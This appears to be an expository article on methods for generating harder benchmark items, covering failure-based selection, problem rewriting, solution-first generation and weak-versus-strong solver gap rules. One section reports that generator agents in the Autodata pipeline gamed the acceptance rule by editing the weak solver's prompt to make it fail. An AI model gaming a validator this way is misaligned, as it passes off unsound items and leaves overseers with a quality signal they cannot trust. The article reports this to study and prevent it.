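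| Valid items that defeat the panel | Valid items kept | Wrong items kept | Share of the kept items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

A selection rule that worked tolerably well with last year's models may therefore yield mostly errors with this year's.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because two groups of people had since relabelled its 50,000 validation images. According to one of these relabellings, the original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the validation images and for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers in the main group got wrong.

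Only about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived, because at least one classifier gave the recorded wrong label for the rest, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived. Just 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what a builder would hope to find. People labelled these photographs, so the exact figures may not apply to items written by an agent. But whenever mislabelled items survive at a higher rate than correct ones, they make up a larger share of the survivors than of the original set.

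Text benchmarks that favour items models fail have a similar problem. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, included only questions that models failed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every revision involved a wrong answer, but on questions where the statement or the answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the corrections. A separate review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam.

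When a coding task seems hard, the fault is often in its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs and finds serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so we can't tell how much selecting for failure raised this rate.

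Expert review on this scale is expensive and still misses faults. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks, which had all passed a review by three experts in 2024. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder, a review done mostly by AI agents flagged 200 tasks, a parallel review by five developers flagged 249, and the two agreed in 74% of cases.

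Reviewing only the unsolved items takes less work than reviewing the whole set, and it covers the items most likely to have errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepts an expert-written question if at most three of five models answer it correctly, and returns any question that no model solves to its author for review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar check on a set of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, reviewing every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong reference answers. The others were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

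Such a review can remove false difficulty and leave real difficulty. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. The models' accuracy was 22% overall and 44% on the 444 images where both relabellings confirmed that the labelled object was the only one present, so the verified images were still hard.

A builder with no budget for review could instead require at least one successful attempt at each item. In the example of 1,000 items, this would remove all 50 wrong ones, but also the 47 or 48 valid ones that the panel never solves, which may be the most useful in the set. Some pipelines therefore select items that a weak solver fails and a strong solver answers correctly.

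### Rewriting a problem until a panel fails

A generator can also lower the solve rate without changing the correct answer. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* to build P2NPCBench, a benchmark of 12 pairs of problems that look alike but belong to different complexity classes. One problem in each pair can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The other is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

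A small change separates the two problems in a pair. Deciding whether two colours are enough to colour a graph takes polynomial time, for example, but with three colours the problem is NP-complete. Finding the cheapest network that connects every site on a map also takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the network has to connect only some of the sites and may pass through the others. A model that recognises a familiar problem from its wording may miss a change like this.

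The pipeline starts with a plain statement of each problem and repeats four steps:

1. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites the statement. It might move the problem to a new setting, put the goal after the constraints, or make an easy problem look as though it needs advanced methods.
2. A validity gate accepts or rejects the new version.
3. A panel of four code-writing models attempts it.
4. Another model reads the attempts and identifies a shortcut that the successful solvers shared. The generator then tries to remove the wording that made the shortcut possible.

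The gate's strictest checks are mostly programs. They run the reference solution on the examples in the new statement, test any added constraint against all the original inputs, and compare the input format and limits with the originals. They also reject any statement that names the complexity class or the algorithm. A model outside the panel must solve the new version, which helps exclude impossible ones. A verifier model from a different company then scores the statement from 0 to 5 on four qualities. The statement needs 5 for faithfulness to the original, at least 4 for clarity and for completeness, and at least 3 for naturalness. High scores can't make up for a failed program check.

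The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if every panel model has failed at some point. The models don't have to fail on the same version, so some may still solve the final statement. On average, the four panel models solved 70.7% of the final polynomial statements and 41.9% of the NP-complete ones.

The finished benchmark has 2,114 statements, many of them successive versions of the same problem. Sayeedi and colleagues tested 12 models on the original statements and on the last version from each chain of rewrites:

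| Complexity class | Original wording | Last rewrite | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 |

The correct answers and complexity classes were meant to stay the same, but a builder who used solve rate alone would conclude that the problems had become much harder.

Faulty rewrites probably explain only a small part of the fall. Three undergraduates who take part in programming contests compared 480 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. By majority vote, they rejected 12 of the NP-complete rewrites (5.0%) and 8 of the polynomial ones (3.3%) because the rewrite had changed the task or introduced an error. Even if every faulty rewrite turned a success into a failure, rates like these would lower accuracy by at most about five points on NP-complete problems and three on polynomial ones.

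The check has limits. Sayeedi and colleagues removed the 20 rejected statements, but nobody reviewed the other 1,650 or so by hand. At the same error rate, about 70 of those would be faulty. The sample was random, but Guo's results suggest that errors would be more common among the statements that most models fail. Reviewing a second sample drawn only from those statements would show whether they do contain more errors. The undergraduates also compared the texts without solving the problems, so they could have missed subtle changes.

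Wording may not explain the rest of the fall either. When rewording could not remove a shortcut because it was part of the problem itself, the pipeline searched for new test inputs that made the previously successful programs fail. Such inputs can make a problem harder by exposing programs that were wrong all along, which is different from making it harder with an unfamiliar description.

Many failures on the NP-complete statements also had little to do with complexity. Crashes made up an estimated 44.1% of failed test cases. In a sample of these crashes, 46.5% came from truncated code or stray prose, and 27.1% from misreading the input format. Together, these two causes account for about a third of all failures on the NP-complete statements. Slow programs were a smaller problem, since giving programs ten times as long to run raised the average solve rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi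 and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the original wording, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the rewriting caused.

### Whether harder wording makes a harder item

Whether harder wording makes an item really harder depends on what the item is for. If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can recognise the structure of a problem in an unfamiliar description, harder wording adds real difficulty. Real tasks seldom come with a textbook name, and a planner who needs to assign frequencies to radio masts may not know that this is graph colouring. For such a benchmark, the item with the original wording is arguably the flawed one, because a model can answer it from memory.

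If the benchmark is meant to test the ability to devise algorithms, the rewritten item is no harder than the original, because the same program solves both. The solve rates differ because the rewritten item is harder to read. When a good programmer fails an item because the input format is hard to find in a long story, the item's difficulty is only apparent.

A generator can disguise trivial items in this way too. It could turn the count of free squares on a grid into a 400-word story about stocktaking in a warehouse, and weaker models might then fail often enough for the item to pass a solve-rate check, even though it still needs no dynamic programming. The rewriting in P2NPCBench also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two classes from 24.6 to 14.5 points, which is a substantial distortion for a benchmark intended to compare them. Sayeedi and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation,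 that part of the original gap came from familiarity with textbook wording.

The builder could separate the possible causes by giving the same solvers three versions of an item: the original, the rewrite, and the rewrite with one plain sentence that names the underlying problem. If the extra sentence brings the solve rate back to the original level, the solvers had trouble recognising the problem. If the rate stays low, the more likely causes are length, the input format or a fault in the rewrite.

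Another way to test an item's difficulty is to give it to a stronger solver. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the polynomial statements in P2NPCBench, while the average across all 12 models was 63.8%. Most of those statements are therefore solvable as written, but they would do little to distinguish between the best models.

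## Making items harder by changing the underlying problem

A generator can make an item harder by editing its wording or by changing the solution it requires. For example, an item might ask for the number of free squares, which a loop can count. Retelling it as a story about stocktaking changes only the wording, like the rewrites in P2NPCBench, and the same loop still solves it. Asking for the number of ways to cover those squares with dominoes changes the solution, because the loop no longer gives the right answer.

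Requiring a new item to have a different solution makes items that only look new easier to catch. A builder can adapt the old item's program to the new input format and run it on the new item. If the program still passes, the new item requires nothing new and fails the check, as a faithful rewording always will. An item that the old program can't solve isn't necessarily harder, since the generator may have swapped a difficult algorithm for an easy one, so the pipeline still has to measure difficulty.

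### Writing the solution before the question

*BenchEvolver* starts from a seed, a coding problem that current models already solve reliably, and works through these steps:

1. A model changes the seed's reference solution into a program built around a different main algorithm. It also explains why the old program would fail.
2. The model derives a statement and test inputs from the new program. Running the program on those inputs gives the expected outputs.
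3. Two other solvers see only the statement. One is a brute-force program, and the other is a language model that works out the answers to the public examples. If they disagree with the reference solution, the pipeline repairs whichever part seems to be at fault, with at most three repairs per problem.
4. Each target model attempts the problem four times. The pipeline accepts the problem only if it ranks at least one level above the seed on a scale based on success rates, and no lower than the version it came from. A model judge can still reject it as artificial or as a near-duplicate.
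5. The accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next change, for up to ten rounds per seed.

One seed gives a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The solver must count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with the same number added to each entry. Each range limits that number to an interval, and the answer is how many values lie in all the intervals. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the added number can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

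The evolved problem replaces the differences with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the digits of two binary numbers differ. The first entry, x, still determines all the others, but its permitted values can now have gaps. For example, if x XOR 2 must be 1 or 2, x can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. Intersecting intervals therefore gives wrong answers, so the solver needs a method that works through the binary digits of x.

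In another seed, the task is to find the largest value that appears exactly once in a list. The first evolved version requires this for up to 500,000 stretches of a list of up to 500,000 numbers. The old program would still give the right answers, but rescanning the list for each stretch could take 250 billion steps. The larger size makes this problem harder because the old method is now too slow, which was not the case in the count of free squares.

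In problem-first generation, the model writes the statement before the solution, so a later check has to establish that a correct solution exists. Starting from the solution avoids this and also helps a model write problems that it can't reliably solve, just as it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. Every generator in the study did worse on its own evolved problems than on the seeds.

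The cross-check is weaker on large inputs. When the brute-force program times out, the pipeline relies on the reference solution alone, so a mistake that appears only on large inputs could go undetected. For scientific code, where brute force is rarely possible, a model writes up to three solutions from the problem statement, and the best of them has to pass only half the tests.

### Yield, validity and the experts' view

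*BenchEvolver* compares the full method with two reduced versions on the same 65 seeds, with GPT-5.4-mini as the generator. One writes the problem first. The other starts from the solution but makes independent one-step changes, with no memory of earlier successes and failures. The table gives the number of seeds that led to at least one accepted problem and the share of accepted problems that Claude Opus 4.7 later judged valid.

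| Version | Easy seeds (of 22) | Medium seeds (of 23) | Hard seeds (of 20) | Total (of 65) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem first | 12 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory | 13 | 15 | 9 | 37 | 86.2% |
| Full method | 17 | 16 | 12 | 45 | 97.7% |

The full method's lead over the problem-first version is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of eight seeds between the two reduced versions could be luck, so it is less clear how much of the gain comes from starting with the solution. A rule that selects for failure tends to collect faulty items, yet only 2.3% of the problems accepted from the full method were invalid, compared with 20.7% from the problem-first version. Validity also depends on the generator, and with Gemini-3-Flash the full method reached only 89.9%.

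Here, showing the generator past verdicts through memory was associated with a higher yield of harder problems, probably because the verdicts covered difficulty as well as validity. This kind of feedback could also teach a generator to write easy items.

Six competitive programming experts reviewed 207 evolved problems and the 72 seed problems they came from, without knowing which were which. On five-point scales, average difficulty rose from 1.83 for the seeds to 3.21 for the evolved problems, and novelty rose from 2.21 to 3.10. The median estimated rating on the scale used by Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1125 to 2100. Clarity also improved, from 4.45 to 4.83, which suggests that the added difficulty did not come from confusing problem statements.

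The experts also listed the algorithms and data structures that each problem needed. In 95.6% of cases, the problems evolved from a seed included a category of algorithm or data structure that the seed did not. The total number of categories rose from 19 to 30, but this overstates the gain in variety, because there were almost three times as many evolved problems as seeds.

Accepting only problems that the target models fail could make the problems look harder than they are, because some of those failures are bad luck. Testing models that played no part in the selection can check for this. On a separate set of 55 problems evolved from hard seeds, the target models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, had success rates that were on average 42 percentage points lower than on the seeds. Six other models' rates were 41 points lower on average. Some of the six are close relatives of the target models,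 but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not, and its rate fell from 83.7% to 23.2%.

LiveCodeBench-Plus, the finished benchmark, combines 64 evolved problems with 27 difficult originals. Success rates on a single attempt (Pass@1) range from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5. Part of that difficulty comes from filtering. The benchmark includes only problems on which the eight tested models' combined success rate was between 5% and 75%, with the lower limit meant to guard against wrong reference answers. Evolved problems also had to score at least 3 out of 5 for quality in a human review. The eight models average about 55% on the 90 evolved problems before filtering and 46% on the final 91 problems.

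### Asking whether the key idea is harder to find

Mathematical problems often have no program to mutate, and a proof has no single output to compare. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents instead. The Evolution Agent studies a problem and its solution, explores variations by running code, and writes a new problem with a full solution. The Solvability Verification Agent looks for contradictions in the problem statement and checks each step of the solution. The Difficulty Verification Agent judges whether an experienced competitor would find the new problem's key idea harder to discover than the original's.

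The third agent gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | The route to the solution is the same or easier |
| 2 | Fail | The problem needs more calculation or more repetitions of the same step |
| 3 | Pass | The standard method no longer works, and the solver needs a new angle |
| 4 | Pass | Standard methods mislead, and the solution needs a deeper insight |
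| 5 | Pass | The problem meets the standard for 4 and is also mathematically elegant |

A score of 2 rejects tedium, such as multiplying longer numbers, even if every model gets the answer wrong.

One seed problem, from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find every composite number whose divisors, listed in increasing order, each divide the sum of the next two. 12 fails because its divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and 2 does not divide 3 + 4. In the evolved problem, each gap between neighbouring divisors must divide the next gap. 12 now qualifies because its gaps are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6. According to the difficulty agent, a solver could solve the original by looking only at the largest divisors, while the new problem requires working from both ends of the list.

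The agents used code for more than checking. Of 646 program runs by Gemini-3-Pro, 43.3% searched for constructions, counterexamples or suitable parameters, and 34.2% verified results or tested edge cases.

Guo and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100 seeds with each of five models. An external judge, GPT-5.2-High, then checked the items that had passed both internal agents:

| Model running the pipeline | Items the external judge certified | Failed drafts per success | Failed on solvability | Failed on difficulty |
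|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98 of 98 | 1.56 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 83 of 97 | 2.57 | 0.78 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94 of 98 | 3.10 | 2.08 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 83 of 94 | 4.11 | 2.65 | 1.46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 74 of 90 | 6.55 | 5.71 | 0.84 |

The last column suggests what a validity check alone would have accepted. The difficulty agent is instructed to assume the solutions are correct, so it presumably receives only drafts that have passed the solvability check. If so, 46% to 64% of the drafts that reached it failed its check, depending on the model, and a pipeline without the difficulty agent would have kept all of them.

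The model that writes the problems also checks them, so a low failure count doesn't necessarily mean that the problems are sound. Seed-2.0-Pro rejected few of its drafts as unsolvable, but the external judge rejected 14 of the 97 that the model had passed.

A human audit largely supports the external judge. A postgraduate mathematician agreed that 126 of 127 certified problems were valid, and gave the same difficulty score as the judge on 79.3% of a sample of 145 problems. However, the auditors also co-wrote the paper. The validity audit covered only problems that the judge had accepted, so it can't show how many valid problems the judge rejected.

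### Whether the solve rates cover the same problems

The difficulty agent gives an opinion and does not measure a solve rate. Guo and colleagues tested six solvers afterwards. Here are the results for the items written by two of the five models:

| Solver | Seeds | DeepSeek-Chat's items | Gemini-3-Pro's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16% | 19% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 48% | 34% | 8% |
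| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 70% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 70% | 70% | 61% |

Most rates fell, but GPT-5.2-High stayed at 70% on DeepSeek-Chat's items, and DeepSeek-Chat did slightly better on its own items than on the seeds. All these items had scored at least 3 for difficulty.

The seed and evolved solve rates don't cover the same problems. Each solver's seed rate is identical in all five comparisons, so it must refer to all 100 seeds, although only 74 to 98 of them led to a certified item. For DeepSeek-Chat, 17 seeds have no evolved counterpart. GPT-5.2-High solved 70 of the 100 seeds, so it solved between 53 and 70 of the 83 that do have one, or 64% to 84%. Its apparently unchanged rate of 70% could therefore be anything from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of six.

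It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the rates on evolved items. With 83 items, no whole number of successes rounds to the 15% reported for Qwen3-235B. The grading scheme allows half marks, which could explain the figure. The percentages could also be out of 100 items, with excluded items counted as failures. If so, GPT-5.2-High solved 70 of the 83 evolved items, or 84%, and found them no harder than the matching seeds.

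The judge may also have contributed to this result. GPT-5.2-High decided which items were solvable and then attempted them, and it may have been more likely to certify items as solvable when it could follow their solutions.

The results for Gemini-3-Pro's items are much more reliable, because only two seeds are missing. GPT-5.2-High's rate fell by seven to ten points, depending on the calculation, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell by about 40 points. Changing the underlying problem can clearly make it harder, but a passing score from the difficulty agent doesn't guarantee that the new problem is harder.

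Guo and colleagues also report a matched comparison, limited to cases where a solver had answered the seed correctly and human reviewers had confirmed that the evolved item was valid. The solver failed the evolved item in 166 of these 338 cases (49.1%). This comparison avoids the problem of missing seeds, but it can only record losses because it excludes cases where the solver failed the seed. A solver that answered correctly at random half the time would fail about half the evolved items even if they were no harder than the seeds. Also counting the cases where a solver failed the seed but solved the evolved item would give a fair estimate of the change in difficulty.

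### Keeping the correct actions and making them harder to find

Keren and colleagues also begin with the solution. Their pipeline, TASTE, writes tasks for customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated user and use software tools to look up or change records. It first chooses a sequence of tool calls, such as finding a booking, searching for flights and changing the reservation. A simple statistical model learns which tools plausibly follow one another and proposes sequences. A language model judged 86.7% of the trained model's sequences plausible, compared with 6.7% of random ones.

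A language model then writes a plain task that requires the chosen sequence. To make the task harder, the pipeline rewrites the user's instructions and adds misleading records to the database, but leaves the correct calls and their details unchanged. In one plain airline task, the user supplies every booking number and asks for a $50 certificate for a delay. In the harder version, the user withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, falsely claims a higher membership tier and demands $150. The agent still has to make the same changes and issue the $50 certificate.

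This makes tasks harder for the agents tested. In the airline and retail domains, two agents' success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the versions that Gemini-3 hardened than on the plain ones. The researchers also adapted the method to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps without a simulated user. Four agents solved 84% to 86% of the plain tasks and 50% to 60% of the hardened ones.

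The comparison with the original benchmark, τ²-Bench, combines the effect of hardening the tasks with the effect of making them longer. With GPT-5.2 playing the user, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82% to 56%. But the average correct sequence had also grown from 2.84 calls to 11.36, and longer sequences are harder by themselves. Among the new tasks, agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on long sequences than on short ones. Comparing plain and hardened tasks better measures how much difficulty the difficult users and misleading records add.

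To check that a task is solvable, another agent attempts it using a scrambled list of the correct calls with some details hidden. Keren and colleagues tested this check on tasks from the original benchmark that others had already corrected. It accepted 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail ones. It rejected all eight invalid airline tasks but seems to have accepted about two of the nine invalid retail ones. Mistaken rejections probably make the finished set easier, because a milder version can replace a rejected hard one. Keren and colleagues also examined all 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved and found them valid.

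### What "harder" means in each pipeline

| | What changes | What decides whether the new item is hard enough |
|---|---|---|
| *BenchEvolver* | The algorithm | Target models' success rate, followed by a model judge |
| Guo and colleagues | The key idea in the solution | A model judge's comparison with the seed |
| Keren and colleagues | The user's behaviour and the surrounding records | For customer-service tasks, nothing beyond the instructions to make the task harder |

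The customer-service tasks do not count as new under the old-program check, since replaying the original tool calls would still produce the right result. But service agents have to handle mistaken or evasive customers, so the added difficulty is relevant to a customer-service benchmark. In a test of planning long sequences of actions, the added difficulty would be closer to the harder wording in P2NPCBench.

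Each pipeline can let through a different kind of weak item. A success-rate rule can admit tedious problems if the judge used alongside it misses them. A judge's comparison can admit problems that sound deeper but that solvers find no harder, as may have happened with some of DeepSeek-Chat's items. A pipeline with no difficulty requirement can admit a rewrite that barely changes the task, as long as it remains solvable. A builder could catch more of these items by requiring that solvers succeed less often on the new item than on its seed and that a judge find the extra work isn't merely tedious. For coding items, the program that solved the seed should also fail on the new item.

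## Accepting items by the gap between a weak and a strong solver

Because a single solver's failures don't show whether an item is hard or broken, some builders give each item to two solvers of different ability and keep it only if the strong one succeeds and the weak one struggles. The first condition guards against broken items, because a strong solver will seldom reproduce a wrong reference answer. The second guards against trivial items, because a weak solver can usually do those too. On the three grid items, the rule would probably work like this:

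| Item | Weak solver | Strong solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the free squares | Succeeds | Succeeds | Rejected as too easy |
| Count the domino coverings | Fails | Succeeds | Accepted |
| Give one covering, with only the stored one marked correct | Fails | Fails | Rejected as possibly broken |

A strong solver may fail an item because the item is flawed or because it is sound but exceptionally difficult, and *AgentFrontier* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) has human experts tell which. Its weak solver is a model without tools, and its strong solver is an agent that can search, browse and run code. The method sets aside items that the weak solver answers. Of the others, it keeps those that the strong solver answers at least once in three tries, and the experts review the rest.

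The strong solver also limits how hard the finished set can be. For the ZPD Exam, Chen and colleagues kept questions that a baseline model failed three times without tools and answered correctly all three times with them. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 8.2% without tools and 93.1% with them. The exam separates models with tools from models without them, but it leaves little room to compare the best models with tools. Comparing frontier models would require a strong solver with an advantage over them, such as more computing time or access to the source material.

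Another way around this limit is to check the answer without solving the whole task. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) generates analysis tasks from professional documents such as company filings. One agent writes the reference analysis, and a second agent, given the same passages but not the first agent's conclusions, has to reach the same conclusions. This is easier than solving the task, because a solver has to find the passages first. Six models passed between 19.4% and 66.4% of the finance tasks, yet two reviewers with finance backgrounds found that 93.5% of a sample of 186 needed no substantive revision.

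The gap measures what educational testers call item discrimination, the degree to which an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A negative value means that the weaker ones do better. An item that separates two models may not separate people in the same way. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), discrimination computed from the answers of many language models had a rank correlation of only 0.231 with discrimination among human readers.

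### Autodata's questions about computer science papers

Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, built a pipeline at Meta that uses this rule to write questions about research papers. A main agent directs the work and passes on feedback. The other roles are:

- **Challenger.** It reads a paper and writes some context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
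- **Quality verifier.** It rejects questions whose context gives away the answer, questions that need only recall, and badly formed rubrics.
- **Weak and strong solvers.** Each answers three times, seeing the context and the question but not the paper. The weak solver is Qwen3.5-4B and the strong one is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters.
- **Judge.** It scores every answer against the rubric.

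Kimi-K2.6 fills all the roles except those of the two solvers.

The pipeline accepts a question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.20. The first two conditions guarantee a gap of more than 0.15, so the third excludes only questions with a gap between 0.15 and 0.20, such as 0.66 against 0.48. The strong solver runs only if the weak one has scored poorly, which saves computing time.

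After a rejection, the main agent tells the challenger which earlier questions were too easy, which the strong solver also failed, and which the quality verifier rejected. It also asks for an entirely new question from a different angle. This feedback penalises the challenger for switching to simpler questions, which feedback about validity alone would not do.

For comparison, Kulikov and colleagues had the challenger write questions by ordinary prompting, in which it reasons about the source and then writes a question once:

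| | Ordinary prompting | Accepted by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 |
| Average number of rounds | 1 | 6.59 |

Questions from ordinary prompting hardly distinguished the two solvers, despite their difference in size. The loop's first drafts had the same weakness. They were usually broad questions about the paper's main points, which a small model could answer plausibly. Across 880 rounds before an acceptance, 80% of the failures were questions that the weak solver answered too well. Later drafts asked about particular steps of an algorithm, details of experiments or numerical claims.

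Another 13% of the failures were questions that the strong solver could not reliably answer either. Most rejected drafts never reached the strong solver, so this share understates how often it failed on the drafts it received. If these 880 rounds were typical, they led to about 157 accepted questions, while about 114 others passed the weak-solver check but failed the strong-solver check. Requiring only a low score from the weak solver would therefore have let in roughly two unsuitable questions for every three good ones.

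### How much of the gap is real

The figure of 0.314 partly reflects the acceptance rule, which excluded every question with a gap below 0.20. A question can also pass by luck. In a related experiment on science problems, the pipeline accepted a problem if the weak solver got it right at most once in four attempts and the strong solver got it right at least three times in four. If both solvers have an even chance of solving a problem, there is no real gap, yet each condition holds with probability 5/16 and both hold together about 10% of the time. If a generator writes ten such problems, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

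A builder can correct for this by testing the accepted items again with new attempts. *Autodata* includes such a retest for the weak solver in its training experiment. Before any training, the weak solver averaged 0.366 on 100 held-out questions from the loop, compared with 0.458 on the full set when the pipeline accepted it. The low weak scores were therefore not just bad luck, although a further quality check had changed the set in between. *Autodata* has no matching retest of the strong solver, so the size of the gap on new attempts is unknown.

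The gap rule can miss many faults that the quality check catches. The loop accepted about 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers, but a final pass by the quality verifier rejected more than half of them, leaving about 1,300. The others were rejected for leaked references to the paper, very short contexts or malformed rubrics.

### Training on the accepted questions

If the loop's questions are better practice material, a model should learn more from them than from the same number of ordinary ones. Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver on about 1,300 questions from each source and tested both versions on 100 held-out questions of each kind:

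| Model | Test from ordinary prompting | Test from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Trained on ordinary questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Trained on the loop's questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

An advantage on the loop's own test could come from familiarity with its style of question. The result on the other test is more persuasive, because familiarity favored training on the ordinary questions there, yet training on the loop's questions still scored 0.047 higher. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote both kinds of question, supplied the reward during training and graded the tests, so the trained model may also have learned to write answers that suit Kimi's grading.

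The advantage was much smaller on the science experiment's outside benchmark of 2,113 problems. Training on ordinary problems raised the average from 50.43% to 51.10%, and training on the loop's problems raised it to 51.47%. Some of the improvement also had little to do with harder reasoning, since about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right on held-out problems from the loop did so because the model now finished within its length limit.

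### How agents gamed the gap

A generator can widen the gap without writing a better question by lowering the weak solver's score. Kulikov and colleagues report that agents did this by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. With such a prompt, even a trivial item such as the count of free squares could pass, since the strong solver would count correctly and the weak one would follow its instructions and fail.

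They don't say how often this happened, and they didn't compare these agents with ones that couldn't see the acceptance rule. Still, an instruction to be weak has no obvious purpose except to pass the rule, so it is better evidence that an agent adapted to the validator than a set of easy items would be.

They added constraints to the pipeline in response, and they describe the problem as only partly solved. In the published prompts, the main agent has to test every question through a fixed script. The version for science problems also forbids the agent to start solvers itself or simulate their answers. The prompts for legal questions describe the acceptance criteria as a quality signal, "NOT a target to game", and count making the rubric more lenient as gaming.

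Instructions like these work only if the agent follows them. A safer design would separate roles, as with graders, by keeping the solvers' prompts and settings where the agent can't edit them. A builder could also mix in a few control items that the weak solver is known to answer reliably. If it starts to fail them, something has changed in the solver rather than in the questions.

A second problem was that some questions and rubrics depended on specific experimental numbers from a paper and did not test reasoning that would apply elsewhere. The solvers couldn't see the paper, so the larger model may have done better on these questions because it remembered more or guessed better. In that case, the gap is real but measures memory or guessing instead of reasoning. The science problems seem to have had a similar flaw. Of 687 that Kimi-K2.6 sorted by type, about 20% needed only recall or the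 direct use of a known formula.

Kulikov and colleagues list this second problem as unsolved. One could test for it by giving both solvers the relevant passage of the paper and measuring the gap again. If the gap closes, the question tested knowledge of the passage, and if it remains, the question probably requires some reasoning about the passage.

### Legal questions that started too hard

The same pipeline had the opposite problem with law. Working from court opinions and other legal documents, Kimi-K2.6 wrote first drafts that were too hard for the weak solver to learn from:

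| | Ordinary prompting | Accepted by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.558 | 0.415 |

On many of the first questions, four or five of the weak solver's five attempts scored zero, which makes such questions as little use for training as ones that every attempt gets right. The thresholds from the computer science experiment would have accepted most of these questions. Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge that decided from the pattern of scores whether a question was suitable for training. The loop narrowed the gap between the weak and strong solvers, and scores varied more across attempts at the same question.

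These results are good evidence that models do not always default to easy items. The same model wrote questions about computer science papers that were too easy and questions about legal documents that were too hard. Both the subjects and the prompts differed, so either could be the cause. The legal questions were about twice as long on average, and their rubrics had more criteria. Most were probably not broken, since the strong solver averaged 0.717 on them, though a rubric that requires a particular statute can also make a question hard for a small model.

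The training results are also stronger here, because the test was an outside benchmark, PRBench-Legal, and a second model, GPT-5, graded the answers. Training on 2,800 ordinary questions raised the weak solver's score from 0.280 to 0.377, and training instead on 2,800 questions from the loop raised it to 0.441. The untrained strong solver scored 0.404. However, the benchmark was not completely separate from the loop. The prompts described PRBench's style and typical scores, and the loop's questions became shorter, which brought them closer to the length of PRBench's.

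A benchmark builder might have preferred the first drafts, since a gap of 0.558 separates the two solvers better than one of 0.415. The loop's changes improved the items for training a particular small model, so anyone using the method to build a benchmark should set new thresholds.

### What a higher acceptance rate leaves open

Kulikov and colleagues also used an optimiser to improve the pipeline's prompts automatically. It ran the computer science pipeline, analysed its failures, rewrote the prompts and kept a new version only if more of its questions passed on a set of validation papers. After 233 attempted changes, the share of questions that passed rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This figure is an acceptance rate, though they describe the rise as a substantial improvement in data quality.

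Some of the changes clearly had other effects. The optimiser fixed a formatting fault that had made some evaluations fail because the rubric gave a weight as the text "+8" instead of the number 8. This fix saves usable questions but doesn't make any question better. The optimiser also removed all criteria that deducted points, because they had unfairly lowered the strong solver's scores. This may have made the grading fairer, but it changes the measurement as well as the questions.

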